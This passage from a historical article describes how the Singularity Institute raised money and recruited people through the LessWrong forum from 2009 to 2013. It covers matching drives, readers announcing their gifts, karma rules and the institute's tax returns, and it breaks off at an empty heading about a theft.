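# How the Singularity Institute raised money and recruited people through LessWrong, 2009 to 2013

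## The institute, the forum and how they were connected

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2009 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a public discussion forum on human rationality. Over the next four years the institute used the forum to ask readers for donations, invite them to live and work with its staff, and look for researchers and employees. Staff and readers usually called the institute SIAI or SI until it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

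### The institute by 2009

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Its stated mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The institute argued that machines overtake people in one field after another, and that one of those fields will eventually be the design of AI itself. A machine that designed AI better than people do could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same, so its ability might rise very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"). Its effect on the world would then depend on the goals it started with. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to build an AI whose goals are safe for humanity, which it called Friendly AI. In 2011 it still claimed to be the only organisation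 devoted to catastrophic risks from AI.

Most outsiders probably came across the institute through the Singularity Summit, a conference it had run every year since 2006. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 Summit in New York and that a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Ticket sales would have brought in about $400,000 if everyone had paid full price, but some people presumably did not. A conference of that size is also expensive to put on, and in August 2011 the institute still described the Summit as only beginning to make a profit.

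The rest of its money came from gifts. Forbes reported that Thiel had given more than $100,000 by the time of the 2009 Summit. The 2011 plan contains no headcount, but its goals indicate how small the operation was. If fundraising stayed level, the Singularity Institute expected to redesign its website, enlarge its volunteer program and invite a few more outside researchers. It would hire two more full-time researchers only if fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level, and the same money was also to cover a summer program, prizes and workshops. The managers also wanted lines of credit, because payroll and rent for event spaces kept leaving them short of cash.

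### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky became its other main author. On a page of his website titled *Overcoming Bias*, he recalls writing there every day from August 2007 to May 2009, with around 250,000 pageviews a month. He drew on cognitive psychology, probability theory and decision theory. Each essay built on earlier ones and was best read in order, so the collection became known as "the Sequences". AI came up often, and at the end of 2008 he and Hanson spent weeks debating how fast a self-improving machine might pull ahead of everyone else. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky taught rationality partly to find and train people who could work on AI safety.

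In January 2009 Yudkowsky told Overcoming Bias readers that a more open sister site was coming. He planned to use Overcoming Bias as the new site's front page, with editors moving the best posts by readers there. He changed the plan after talking with Hanson and another colleague. LessWrong got its own front page, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. In a postscript to the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that Michael Vassar was about to become president of the institute, and that anyone in the San Francisco Bay Area who was serious about getting involved might like to talk to one of them while Vassar was in town.

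Sources disagree about when LessWrong began. LessWrong's own wiki gives February 2009, while the short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives early March. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of the domain name to 10 December 2008 and the launch of a test version to 26 February 2009. Visitors to the test version could register and comment, but only administrators could publish posts. On 5 March, Yudkowsky lifted that restriction in *Posting now enabled* (2009) for users who had earned enough votes on their comments. LessWrong therefore opened as a website in February, and became a forum in March if a forum is a place where readers can start their own discussions.

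Yudkowsky moved his old essays to LessWrong as its initial content, and he and his colleagues wrote most of the new material. In a parallel notice on Overcoming Bias, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009), he recommended seven recent posts. Four were his own, two were by Hanson, and one was by Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon. Within weeks, Salamon was screening applicants for the institute.

### Posts, comments, karma and promotion

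The institute published its later appeals as ordinary LessWrong posts with comment threads, so the forum's rules determined who saw them and how readers could reply.

A post is an article that opens a discussion, and comments are the replies beneath it. Registered users could vote either one up or down. The running total of the votes on everything a user had written was that user's karma. Yudkowsky (2009), in *About Less Wrong*, gives the exchange rates. A vote on a post in the main area moved its writer's karma by 10 points, and a vote on a comment moved it by 1. There was also a discussion area for slighter or less finished topics, where a vote on a post counted for 1 point. A main-area post with 25 more upvotes than downvotes thus earned 250 karma, and a comment with the same margin earned 25. (Yudkowsky first published the page on 23 February 2009 and edited it afterwards, so these figures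 describe the settled forum and not necessarily its first weeks.)

Users needed 20 karma points to post in LessWrong's main area and 2 to post in its discussion area. They could cast at most four downvotes per point of karma, so someone who had never contributed could not downvote anything. The software collapsed any comment that fell to −3 or below, and most readers would never open it. When posting began in March 2009, users had to get the 20 points from votes on their comments, although an administrator such as Yudkowsky or Hanson could manually give a newcomer permission to post.

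Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page. By Yudkowsky's account, they looked for new substance, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, so votes were only one consideration. The front page was for casual or busy visitors, while regulars could follow everything. Promotion mattered to fundraisers and recruiters because an appeal left unpromoted would mostly reach people who already read the site closely, and an editor could put it in front of everybody else.

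### Who owned and ran the site

The formal tie between the Singularity Institute and LessWrong is complicated, because the site's pages credit different bodies. At the foot of the About page, Yudkowsky wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, brought LessWrong to its readers, and that Trike Apps, a software company, hosted and maintained it. He added that neither Oxford nor the centre necessarily endorsed anything on the site. The passage does not mention the Singularity Institute, though it was Yudkowsky's host organisation.

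By the end of 2012 the credit for the site had changed. In its winter appeal for donations, the Singularity Institute (2012) told LessWrong's readers that it maintained the site "with generous help from Trike Apps", and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. The claim about content is easy to believe, even though a charity asking for money has good reason to emphasise its own contribution. In the same appeal, the institute credited Yudkowsky with the first twelve posts of a new sequence on the theory of knowledge that year, and other staff with a long list of articles, including a tutorial on Solomonoff induction (a mathematical account of ideal prediction), a guide to running local meetups and several pieces on AI risk. In 2011 the institute had also made it a goal to keep LessWrong active by publishing posts there.

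It is less clear who legally owned the site. *The LessWrong Team*, a page written by the site's later managers after its relaunch in 2017–18, names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as owner of the lesswrong.com domain. The LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page, written by volunteers in 2017 or later, lists the institute as the source of financial support and Trike as the web host, but lists the domain under a community administrator's user name. Both pages were written after 2013, but the institute probably paid for the site and was responsible for it throughout this period, while Trike Apps did the technical work and the Oxford centre lent its name. Users kept the copyright in what they wrote. The software was adapted from the open-source code behind Reddit, the link-sharing site, and outside programmers could contribute to it.

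In August 2011 the Singularity Institute claimed that LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month, along with local groups in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and more than 20 other places. The visitor figure comes only from the institute, in a document meant partly for donors. Web statistics normally count browsers, not people, so a reader who uses two computers is counted twice. Someone who leaves after ten seconds also counts as much as someone who reads every thread. The number of people who followed the forum closely enough to notice an appeal must have been far smaller. The figure also does not show growth since Overcoming Bias, because Yudkowsky's quarter of a million were pageviews, and one visitor can account for dozens of those. Even if far fewer than 100,000 people read it regularly, the forum gave the institute a much wider reach than the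 Summit, which had roughly 1,000 attendees once a year.

### The ban on AI topics and its exception

For its first two months, LessWrong had a rule against discussing the subject the institute existed for. Yudkowsky had announced a moratorium on the singularity at Overcoming Bias on 9 February 2009, because the blog had spent the previous months on that topic at the expense of rationality. LessWrong kept the rule, and an early version of its About page listed two topics for users to avoid until the end of April 2009: the singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The rule was meant to keep the conversation from drifting while the community was getting established.

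Users took the rule seriously but also made fun of it. They referred to "The Topics that Must Not be Named". LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that they sometimes also wrote "The Institute that Must Not be Named". When one reader listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, another told him the thread should not continue until May. Someone in the same thread proposed a sister site for AI, and Salamon thought the idea worth considering because it would keep the rationality forum separate even after the ban ended.

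The institute's first recruitment call, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009), went up while the ban was still in force. It invited readers to apply for a summer of work in the Bay Area and openly discussed the risks of AI. A note near the end exempted the post from the ban as "time-urgent". When a reader asked what the hurry was, the reply was that summer suited people who were still studying, and summer was close. That explanation is reasonable, and nobody hid the exemption, but the exemption let the institute advertise on the forum when readers were not supposed to talk about its work.

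### Dates

The institute changed its leadership, activities and name between 2009 and 2013, while it was running fundraising appeals and programs through LessWrong.

- January 2009: Yudkowsky announced that Tyler Emerson was leaving as executive director and that Vassar was coming in as president.
- July 2011: organisers filed the papers for a separate non-profit to teach rationality, according to Rice. It went by "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when the institute announced its permanent name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).
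- November 2011: Luke Muehlhauser took over the running of the institute, by his own account in the comments under the Singularity Institute's 2012 winter appeal. His title was executive director, and he held it until 2015, as *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has it.
- January 2012: Vassar formally gave up the presidency to work for his new company, Personalized Medicine.
- 6 December 2012: Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation in Mountain View, California, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a future Friendly AI team, so the sale did not pay for daily operations.
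- 19 December 2012: in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that CFAR was now separate and that the institute was turning from movement-building to research.
- 30 January 2013: MIRI (2013) announced its new name. It had agreed to the change as part of the Summit sale, so that people would stop confusing the Singularity Institute with Singularity University.

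## Matching drives and the donation threads

Most of the institute's large appeals on LessWrong were matching drives, in which a few large donors promise to equal every gift that arrives before a deadline, up to a total called the match cap. The institute had used the method before the forum existed. In May 2007 it announced a $400,000 online challenge backed by Peter Thiel, as Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) noted. The money was for long-term research on AI systems that could improve themselves and still be safe. One LessWrong commenter later recalled that the drive had not got halfway to its goal by the deadline, while another thought it had raised about $270,000. Both could be right if the $270,000 included Thiel's half, since that would leave $135,000 from everyone else.

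### The drives from 2010 to early 2013

The institute ran at least six appeals in the three years from early 2010. A dash in the table marks a detail that is still unclear.

| Appeal | Dates | Cap or goal | Matching donors | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 Singularity Research Challenge | to 28 February 2010 | $100,000 | — | $88,160 on the last day |
| Tallinn-Evans challenge | to 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Cap met |
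| Summer 2011 | 22 July to 31 August 2011 | $125,000 | About 20, including Evans, Rob Zahra and Luke Nosek | — |
| Winter 2011 | to 20 January 2012 | $100,000 | Apparently none | About $20,000 in late December |
| Summer 2012 | to 31 July 2012 | $150,000 | "Several major donors" | Cap met on 29 July |
| Winter 2012 | winter of 2012–13 | $115,000 | — | — |

In 2010, the institute was still $11,840 short of its $100,000 goal on the last day of its drive. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed on its final call for donations to readers of his blog at Discover magazine. He thought it worth posting because about a third of them were sympathetic to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. His post shows that people also heard about these drives outside LessWrong.

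The next drive took its name from its two matching donors. Tallinn was a founder of Skype, the internet telephone company, and Evans was chief executive of a startup that made mobile applications. Evans had supported the institute for a long time, and Tallinn had started more recently. Donors filled the $125,000 cap, so the total came to $250,000, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (The institute's old announcements now appear under its later name.)

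For the summer of 2011, the institute drew its matching funds from many more people. The backers listed in *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) include individuals, a company called Quixey and a donor identified only as Clippy. One of the individuals, Rick Schwall, had been commenting on LessWrong since at least September 2009. LessWrong users therefore helped fund the match as well as giving donations that it matched.

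The winter 2011 appeal probably had no match. *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2011) set a $100,000 goal and a deadline but did not offer to double gifts. The institute wanted the money for a new website, research papers and the next Singularity Summit. Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, copied the appeal to LessWrong in the last days of the year, when the total stood at about $20,000. A reader announced a gift of $1,850, but the discussion soon turned to an interview that the charity evaluator GiveWell had published about the institute. One appeal is weak evidence that the missing match caused the slow start, and the institute had asked the same donors for $125,000 only a few months before.

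By July 2012 the institute was running another matching drive, with a higher cap. MIRI (2012) asked for money for its research program and the October Summit, and let donors who preferred rationality training direct their gifts to CFAR. The drive had already raised $70,000 when *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) announced it on LessWrong. One reader was grateful for the post, having missed the drive until then. Muehlhauser (2012), in *August 2012 Newsletter*, reported that the institute raised the other $80,000 and reached its goal by about 6 pm on 29 July. The LessWrong post may have helped, but the deadline was also approaching and people could hear about the drive from the institute's own website, so nobody can say how much of the $80,000 came from the forum.

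Ordinary donors gave $275,000 in the two drives that certainly filled, and the matching donors had promised the same again.

### What a matched gift was worth

While a drive is below its cap, a gift of *d* dollars brings the institute 2*d*, so the institute could truthfully tell donors that the matching donors would double their gifts. How much a donor really adds is harder to work out, because some of the 2*d* might have arrived anyway.

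The amount a gift adds during a matching drive depends on what the matching donors would otherwise do with their money and whether other people would fill the cap. If the cap is *C* and everyone else gives a total of *X* before the deadline, a gift of *d* unlocks *m* dollars of matching money, where *m* is the smaller of *d* and *C* − *X*, or zero if *X* is at or above the cap. If *q* is the chance that the institute would never have received the matching money without the drive, the gift adds *d* + *qm* on average.

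Suppose that someone gives $500 in a drive with a $125,000 cap. The table gives the institute's extra income from that one decision.

| Total from everyone else | Matching donors would otherwise keep their money | Matching donors would give it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $124,500 or less | $1,000 | $500 |
| $124,800 | $700 | $500 |
| $125,000 or more | $500 | $500 |

The advertised doubling is correct in only one of the six cells. A donor might think there was an even chance that the drive would end at least $500 short, and that it would otherwise fill without help. If the donor also thought there was a separate even chance that the matching donors meant their threat to keep the money, the donor should expect a $500 gift to add $625. The gift could add less than $500 if it helps to fill the progress bar and someone else, seeing that the drive has succeeded, decides to wait for the next one.

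The summer 2012 drive reached its $150,000 goal on 29 July, two days early. Without a given $500 donation from the middle of that month, the institute would have been at $149,500 that evening, and it would almost certainly have raised the remaining $500 in the two days left. The donation therefore had almost no effect on the match, and the same is true of nearly every other small gift in that drive. Together, though, the small gifts did secure the matching money, if the matching donors were serious about their condition, because without any of them there would have been nothing to match. Readers deciding as a group whether to give could reasonably count on the doubling, but a reader deciding alone usually could not.

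The last day of the 2010 challenge was a better time for a lone donor to give. With hours left and $11,840 still to raise, a $500 gift had a fair chance of unlocking $500 in matching funds that no other donor would have unlocked.

All of this assumes that the large donors would have kept their money if the drive had failed. A LessWrong user called bentarm doubted this during the summer 2011 drive, when about 20 regular donors supposedly had spare money that they would give only if somebody else gave the same amount. Bentarm asked what they would otherwise do with the money, and whether they had all signed an agreement to spend it on a giant party.

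One of the matching donors took up the idea. This donor had $1,100 budgeted but unlikely to be spent, and proposed to give the same percentage of it as the drive reached of its cap. If the drive filled, the institute would get the whole $1,100, and Microsoft (presumably the donor's employer) would match it. If the drive reached only 80%, the institute would get $880 each from the donor and Microsoft. The donor would spend the remaining $220 on a party that would not have happened otherwise, and promised to post tasteful pictures.

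The $1,100 was a little under 1% of the $125,000 match. Within that slice, each dollar from an ordinary donor brought in one dollar from the matching donor and one from Microsoft, so the institute received three. This made very little difference across the whole drive. An ordinary gift of $500 would unlock $4.40 of the $1,100 and the same amount from Microsoft, for a total of $1,004.40 instead of $1,000. The party mattered more because it made the match truly conditional, so the institute would lose money if readers gave less. The donor had changed an earlier plan in response to bentarm's question, but described the new one as totally non-binding, so readers still had to trust a stranger to follow it.

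Another matching donor pointed to a cryptographically signed email that set out the terms of the pledge. Such a signature is good evidence of who wrote a message, but not of what the writer would have done with the money if the drive had failed.

A third commenter used a small model to try to show that a conditional pledge could at least be sincere. In the model, giving *x* dollars to the institute is worth *x*^(1/3) to a donor, and spending *x* dollars on pleasure is worth *x*. Each further dollar given is therefore worth less than the last, while the value of a dollar spent on pleasure stays the same. The two are equal at $1, which the commenter took as the most the donor would give alone. If another person matches each dollar, giving is worth (2*x*)^(1/3), and the two are equal at √2, or about $1.41. The donor would therefore willingly give a dollar outright and another 41 cents on condition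 of a match.

The model mistakenly compares the total value of the money given with the total value of the money spent. A donor who wants the best result should compare the value of the next cent given with that of the next cent spent, which makes the best gift about 19 cents without a match and 27 cents with one. The ratio is still √2, so the argument still holds. It shows that a rational person could sincerely make a matching pledge, but it can't show that the 20 people on the institute's list did so. It also assumes that a donor who unlocks a stranger's dollar values it as much as another dollar of their own.

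Commenters also suggested motives for matching that didn't involve withholding money. Large donors might enjoy the status, or want to create an event that people would link to and talk about. One commenter guessed that Thiel had used the 2007 challenge to gauge popular support for the institute, and that the disappointing response had probably made him give less afterwards. If so, a small gift could influence a large donor's future giving even if it didn't affect the current match. Small gifts also helped the institute under a US tax rule that requires public charities to draw some of their income from many donors. But if a large donor mainly wanted status or publicity, the pledged money would probably have reached the institute eventually, so the true multiplier for an ordinary gift was closer to one than to two.

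### Why readers announced their gifts

LessWrong readers often said publicly how much they had donated, which supporters of many charities would find a little vulgar. Yudkowsky had argued for the practice in a 2009 LessWrong essay, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*.

He compared two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he had to attend when he was young, members called out their pledges from their seats after the rabbi and the treasurer explained the year's expenses. Later he ran an annual appeal over the internet for "a nonprofit organization that may not be named". The nonprofit was almost certainly the institute, and the wording was a joke about LessWrong's early ban on AI topics. He wrote the appeal with some care and sent it to several mailing lists, whose members were mostly programmers, atheists, libertarians and science-fiction fans.

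People immediately began to post their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organisation's mission. Others suggested other places it could find money, but did not offer to contact those sources themselves. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, some with enthusiastic notes. One person gave $111.11, explaining that they had decided to add a bit more, and then a bit more again. None of these donors told the mailing lists, so a donor who read the discussion the next day would have found only arguments against giving.

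Yudkowsky thought that people like his readers were comfortable objecting but embarrassed to agree. He asked them to imagine a conference where the first two people at the microphone only want to say that the talk was brilliant. Most of them would find this alarming, though a queue of people with objections would seem normal. He argued that a group that voices only its disagreements misleads its members about what the others think, just as a cult does when doubters keep quiet and everyone mistakes their silence for agreement. Such a group, however clever its members, will struggle to do anything that takes more than one person.

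His remedy was close to what the synagogue did. People who gave would say so without drama, those with nothing to give would stay silent, and those with objections would raise them at another time. For readers who disliked that last condition, his fallback was for supporters and opponents both to speak in public.

The fallback of letting donors speak is easier to defend, because it corrects a real bias if donors are invisible and critics are not. Asking critics to wait goes further, because it removes objections while people are deciding whether to give. That would suit a synagogue whose members have already decided they want one better than a public forum, where many readers may be hearing about the charity for the first time.

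Some readers took the essay seriously. Schwall cited it in 2009 when he replied to a user who had doubted that his activities would do much to save humanity. Less than two years later, he was one of the institute's matching donors.

### The Tallinn-Evans thread

The thread for the Tallinn-Evans drive, around the end of 2010, closely resembled the synagogue appeal. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, started it by copying Michael Anissimov's announcement from the institute's blog. Anissimov gave the terms of the match and listed what the institute had done: visiting fellows had worked on research for two to three months at a time, the resident research staff had grown from three to four, and Yudkowsky had just finished the first draft of a book on rationality. Sotala added that he thought the institute was finally getting its "paper-writing machinery into gear", and that readers should donate so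 that this could continue. He also disclosed that he had been a visiting fellow from April to July 2010.

Readers then began to post how much they had given. One had just given $2,700. Others reported 500 euros, 500 Canadian dollars, 23,000 Indian rupees (about $500), $100 and £10. The person who gave 500 euros said they mentioned it to encourage others. This seems to have worked on at least one reader, who had recently donated and gave a little extra because of "all the great social pressure". Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's essay was almost certainly the main reason so many people were announcing their gifts.

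Other users upvoted the announcements and asked questions about them. When someone mentioned writing a cheque, another user asked whether they also planned to mail it. The donor confirmed having mailed it, addressed to the institute. The exchange was good-humoured, but the question was fair, since nobody on the forum could check whether someone had made the gift they announced.

Some people made deals with each other during the drive. A reader who had never given a significant amount before offered $500 if someone else would give twice as much. A user called wmorgan gave $1,000, and the reader then paid the $500. With Tallinn and Evans matching both gifts, the institute stood to receive $3,000. The reader's offer worked like the institute's, but on a smaller scale and between two people talking directly. It may also have been more persuasive, because wmorgan could be fairly confident that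 the $500 depended on the $1,000, while few readers can have believed that Tallinn's money depended on their gifts.

Early in the drive, a donor who had just given $1,370 compared the gifts announced in the thread with the progress bar on the institute's website. The bar had been at $8,500 before that gift, and the donor estimated that the gifts announced in the thread came to about $6,700, which would be 79% of the total. If the same share held for the whole drive, LessWrong readers would have given nearly $99,000 of the $125,000.

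The calculation doesn't work. The drive had raised less than 7% of the cap, and the count came just after the appeal reached people who were unusually likely to respond quickly and then talk about it. Donors who heard through a newsletter or a personal call might well give later, and a few large gifts from them would greatly change the proportions. Some of the $6,700 may also have been missing from the $8,500, because a reader could announce a cheque days before the institute received it. Other LessWrong readers surely gave without saying so, which would make the thread's count too low. Getting from $6,700 to $99,000 would take another 184 announcements of $500 each. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that forum users supplied much of the drive's early money, when an empty progress bar might have discouraged other people.

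Readers kept track of the total as it rose. One commenter reminded others that the institute was still more than $31,000 short. Near the end, someone mailed a $1,000 cheque and noted that it brought the total to $123,700. When the drive reached its target, a reader reported that "they (we)" had made it, which suggests that at least some donors had come to see the target as their own. In its message of thanks, the institute invited donors to appear on a new page of its website with their names, locations and reasons for giving, and suggested meeting other supporters at LessWrong's local groups.

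### Objections to the method

A reader of the Tallinn-Evans thread thought matching looked rather like blackmail, because the large donors had money to spare and were willing to give it, but would refuse unless other people met their demands in time.

Another reader replied that the situation was symmetrical. Suppose A and B each have a dollar. Each would rather spend it on a luxury than have the institute get $1, but would give up the luxury if the institute got $2. Acting separately, both keep their money. If each agrees to give provided the other does, the institute gets $2 and both prefer the result. The reader compared this to poverty in poor countries, arguing that many people who are unwilling to give large sums now would gladly give $1,000 if everyone else in the rich world did the same.

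This is a good answer to the charge of blackmail, because A and B, unlike a victim of blackmail, can each turn the offer down and be no worse off than before. It is less convincing as a description of the actual drive, because it assumes that A and B would each rather buy luxuries than give the institute an unmatched dollar. Tallinn said in the announcement that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated". Someone who believes that would presumably give whatever readers did, unless he had an even better cause in mind. If Tallinn would have given anyway, nobody was coercing the readers, but the match gave them an exaggerated idea of their own influence.

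The deadlines drew similar suspicion. Commenters in the summer 2011 thread discussed why a donor would match gifts in August but not in September. One thought the reason was partly psychological, since people act on limited offers and put off open-ended ones. A progress bar has the same effect, and meeting a target early makes both the charity and its donors look good. Another commenter thought the reason was simply that promising to match an unlimited amount is risky, but the cap already limits that risk. A donor could offer to match the next $125,000 whenever it arrived, so the deadline was probably meant mainly to hurry people along, and perhaps to help the institute plan its year.

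Hurrying people can do some good, but it can also lead them into mistakes. One donor in the Tallinn-Evans thread had been waiting for a quote on a life insurance policy to pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. Because of the deadline, the donor stopped waiting, gave $500, and regretted not having done it sooner. The reader who mailed the $1,000 cheque did so before moving the money into the account, and admitted that this was possibly a bad decision.

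Deadlines also led some people to give earlier. One reader, annoyed at having made an annual donation a few days before the drive began, promised to make the next year's gift, of at least $1,000, before 20 January. The institute would probably have received that money later in 2011 anyway. A drive's final total therefore includes some money that the drive only brought forward, so it is too high as a measure of what the drive achieved.

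Commenters joked about karma more than they argued about it. One claimed to detest the institute but love the idea of turning money into karma. Another congratulated the institute on finding a way to make money from LessWrong by selling karma points, either by accident or through "sheer Slytherin genius" (Slytherin is the house for cunning students in the Harry Potter books). The joke had some truth to it, since a newcomer who received 20 upvotes for announcing a donation could earn the right to post in the main area.

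Still, this differed from an ordinary sale because the votes came from other readers, and the institute could not promise them to anyone. Votes also did not rise in proportion to the amount donated, and a commenter thought it unlikely that they would. A donor who wanted karma could get it more easily by writing a good comment, or by lying about a gift. The more serious worry is that readers upvoted people who gave and downvoted at least one person who argued against giving. Those who had downvoted the critic said that they were reacting to his sneering tone and to mistakes in his reasoning. Another commenter found it disheartening that a community of rationalists was so quick to muffle dissent. Since the software hid unpopular comments, a few downvotes could bring a thread closer to Yudkowsky's stronger proposal, under which critics keep quiet during the appeal.

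The gift of $2,700 worried people for a different reason, because the donor described it as the current balance of a bank account and hoped to find more before the drive ended. Another reader called the gift admirable, but asked how someone without a bank balance would cope with an unexpected disaster, and whether it was rational in general for people to give the institute all their savings. The donor replied that they also had substantial savings in stocks and bonds, a secure and well-paid job with health insurance, and family and friends who could help in a crisis. They had no debts apart from a credit card paid off every month, and no expenses due before the next paycheck. The gift was therefore less reckless than it sounded, but people in the thread were following one another's example, and a student who read the announcement and missed the explanation could have wrongly concluded that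 it was safe to donate everything they had.

People who gave small amounts faced a different pressure. One reader sent $15 each to the institute, the health charity VillageReach and Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online. Others on the thread held that a donor should give everything to whichever charity does the most good per dollar. One commenter was uncomfortable that someone who announced a gift got a reply indirectly calling it irrational and too small. Another explained why a divided gift is still worth making. If charity A does two units of good per pound and charity B does one, £100 does 200 units of good at A and 100 at B, so giving to B is still worthwhile even though A is the better choice. The reader who gave £10 did so to make themselves more likely to give a larger amount later, having read that small gifts have this effect.

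Some of the institute's supporters complained that it was bad at marketing, not that it was too manipulative. During the winter 2011 appeal, a reader told Louie and his colleagues that their list of future plans undersold them. The first item was the Summit, which generally broke even, so another donation would make no difference to it. The second was a new website, which was unlikely to excite anyone. The reader wanted a long page that argued from the beginning why the institute was the best use of a donor's money. They wrote a rough draft and offered to spend a couple more hours on it if the institute planned to use it. The reply was that the draft was good enough for the institute to do the editing itself if it decided to use the page.

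## How much of the institute's money came from readers

The donation threads showed what LessWrong readers gave but very little of what other donors gave. The institute's tax returns give total donations for comparison. Up to about 2010, a few rich donors supplied most of the money. Readers' gifts are harder to measure, but in 2012 they probably made up between a sixth and a third of all donations.

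### Income and spending

US charities report their finances every year on Form 990, a public return. The figures below for 2010 to 2013 come from the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page in a database of these returns run by the news organisation ProPublica. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Total income | Gifts | Programs, mainly the Summit | Sale of assets | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
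| 2008 | — | — | — | — | More than income |
| 2009 | $631,794 | — | — | — | Less than in 2008 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 |

The first two rows are less reliable. The 2009 figure is gross receipts, meaning all income before costs. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, sent it to Holden Karnofsky, who interviewed her colleagues for GiveWell in February 2011. The entries on 2008 and on spending in 2009 come from Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong post by a reader who had gone through the old returns.

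The institute filed a short return for 2008 and a full one for 2009, but this does not necessarily mean its income had jumped. The IRS had lowered its threshold, and for 2009 it required a full return from any charity with gross receipts of $500,000 or more (IRS 2009).

The asset sales were presumably payments for the Summit. Without them, the institute's income was about $1.3 million in 2012 and a little more in 2013. The institute's spending nearly halved in 2013, when it no longer had a large conference to run.

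Donations to the institute did not follow the forum's growth. The number of respondents to LessWrong's user surveys grew by about 650% between 2009 and 2011, yet donations fell by 12% in 2011. The next survey drew only 10% more people, and donations rose by 51%. New readers may take a year or two to start giving, but a few large donations could also explain most of the changes.

### Reinhart's examination of the accounts

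Readers could find few outside views of the institute. After people had asked GiveWell several times what a donation was worth, it replied in *Singularity Summit* (2010), but the writer knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar.

Reinhart had no connection with the institute and had never given it money. After reading about its visiting fellows and rationality camps, he pledged on LessWrong to pay for one person to attend a short camp, and wondered whether he should give more. Another user, gwern, had recently analysed the Girl Scouts' finances and encouraged readers to check charities for themselves. Reinhart therefore downloaded the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009, copied the numbers into a spreadsheet and compared them with what he had expected.

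He had expected the institute to be losing money, and the Summit too. He had also guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and that futurists and rationalists kept the place going with small gifts. He was wrong on all four counts. The institute had taken in more than it spent every year except 2008, when it seemed to be using up its surplus from 2007. The Summit made money in 2010, and Yudkowsky earned somewhat more than $70,000. (The 2009 return put his pay at about $95,000, but he explained in the comments that the payroll company had counted his first month's salary for 2010 in the wrong year.)

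Reinhart wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" when he predicted a broad base of small donations. Public donations had grown since 2006 because of new gifts from large donors. In 2007, Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts, all made before LessWrong existed, totaled $323,000, which was most of what the institute received from donors that year. People at the institute had told Reinhart that 2010 was its best year so far for the number of donors, so he expected the next return to show a somewhat broader base, but he did not think the institute would stop depending on its largest supporters.

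His list of donors left out known gifts below $5,000. He compiled it from the 2009 return, the institute's public donor page and a conversation with the institute about an earlier gift from Thiel. The list is good evidence of how much the largest donors gave, but it can't show how many people gave $50. In a comment under the post, Louie Helm, who worked for the institute, asked readers to help its Facebook fundraising page reach $10,000, because it was stuck at $9,606.01. Thiel's gift in 2007 was 13 times that total. Most small donors probably gave by other routes, so the page gives only a rough idea of small donations.

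Reinhart also reported that officers' pay had jumped in 2006 and then fallen steadily while donations rose, and took this as a sign of careful management. But executive pay later rose from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011, then fell to $221,132 by 2013, according to the returns on ProPublica. These totals do not look extravagant for several people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and one commenter thought that Vassar, on $52,000, was paying himself too little.

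The returns contained small mistakes. One sum was off by less than $5. The opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 too low, apparently because the institute had left some program expenses out of part of the previous return. Later balances were as expected, so Reinhart did not think any money was missing. He was more concerned that the institute's reserves would not cover a year of running costs. He suggested that it save more, move somewhere cheaper and tell donors more about the researchers' work.

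He admitted that the work had made him a supporter. He had decided to give more than his original pledge, though he still had to settle on an amount his wife would accept. He also urged other donors to announce their gifts on LessWrong, citing Yudkowsky's essay on cooperation. These are reasons to be a little wary of his praise for the institute's efficiency. His finding about large donors is easier to trust, because it contradicted what he had believed and a fundraiser would be unlikely to advertise it.

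### The theft

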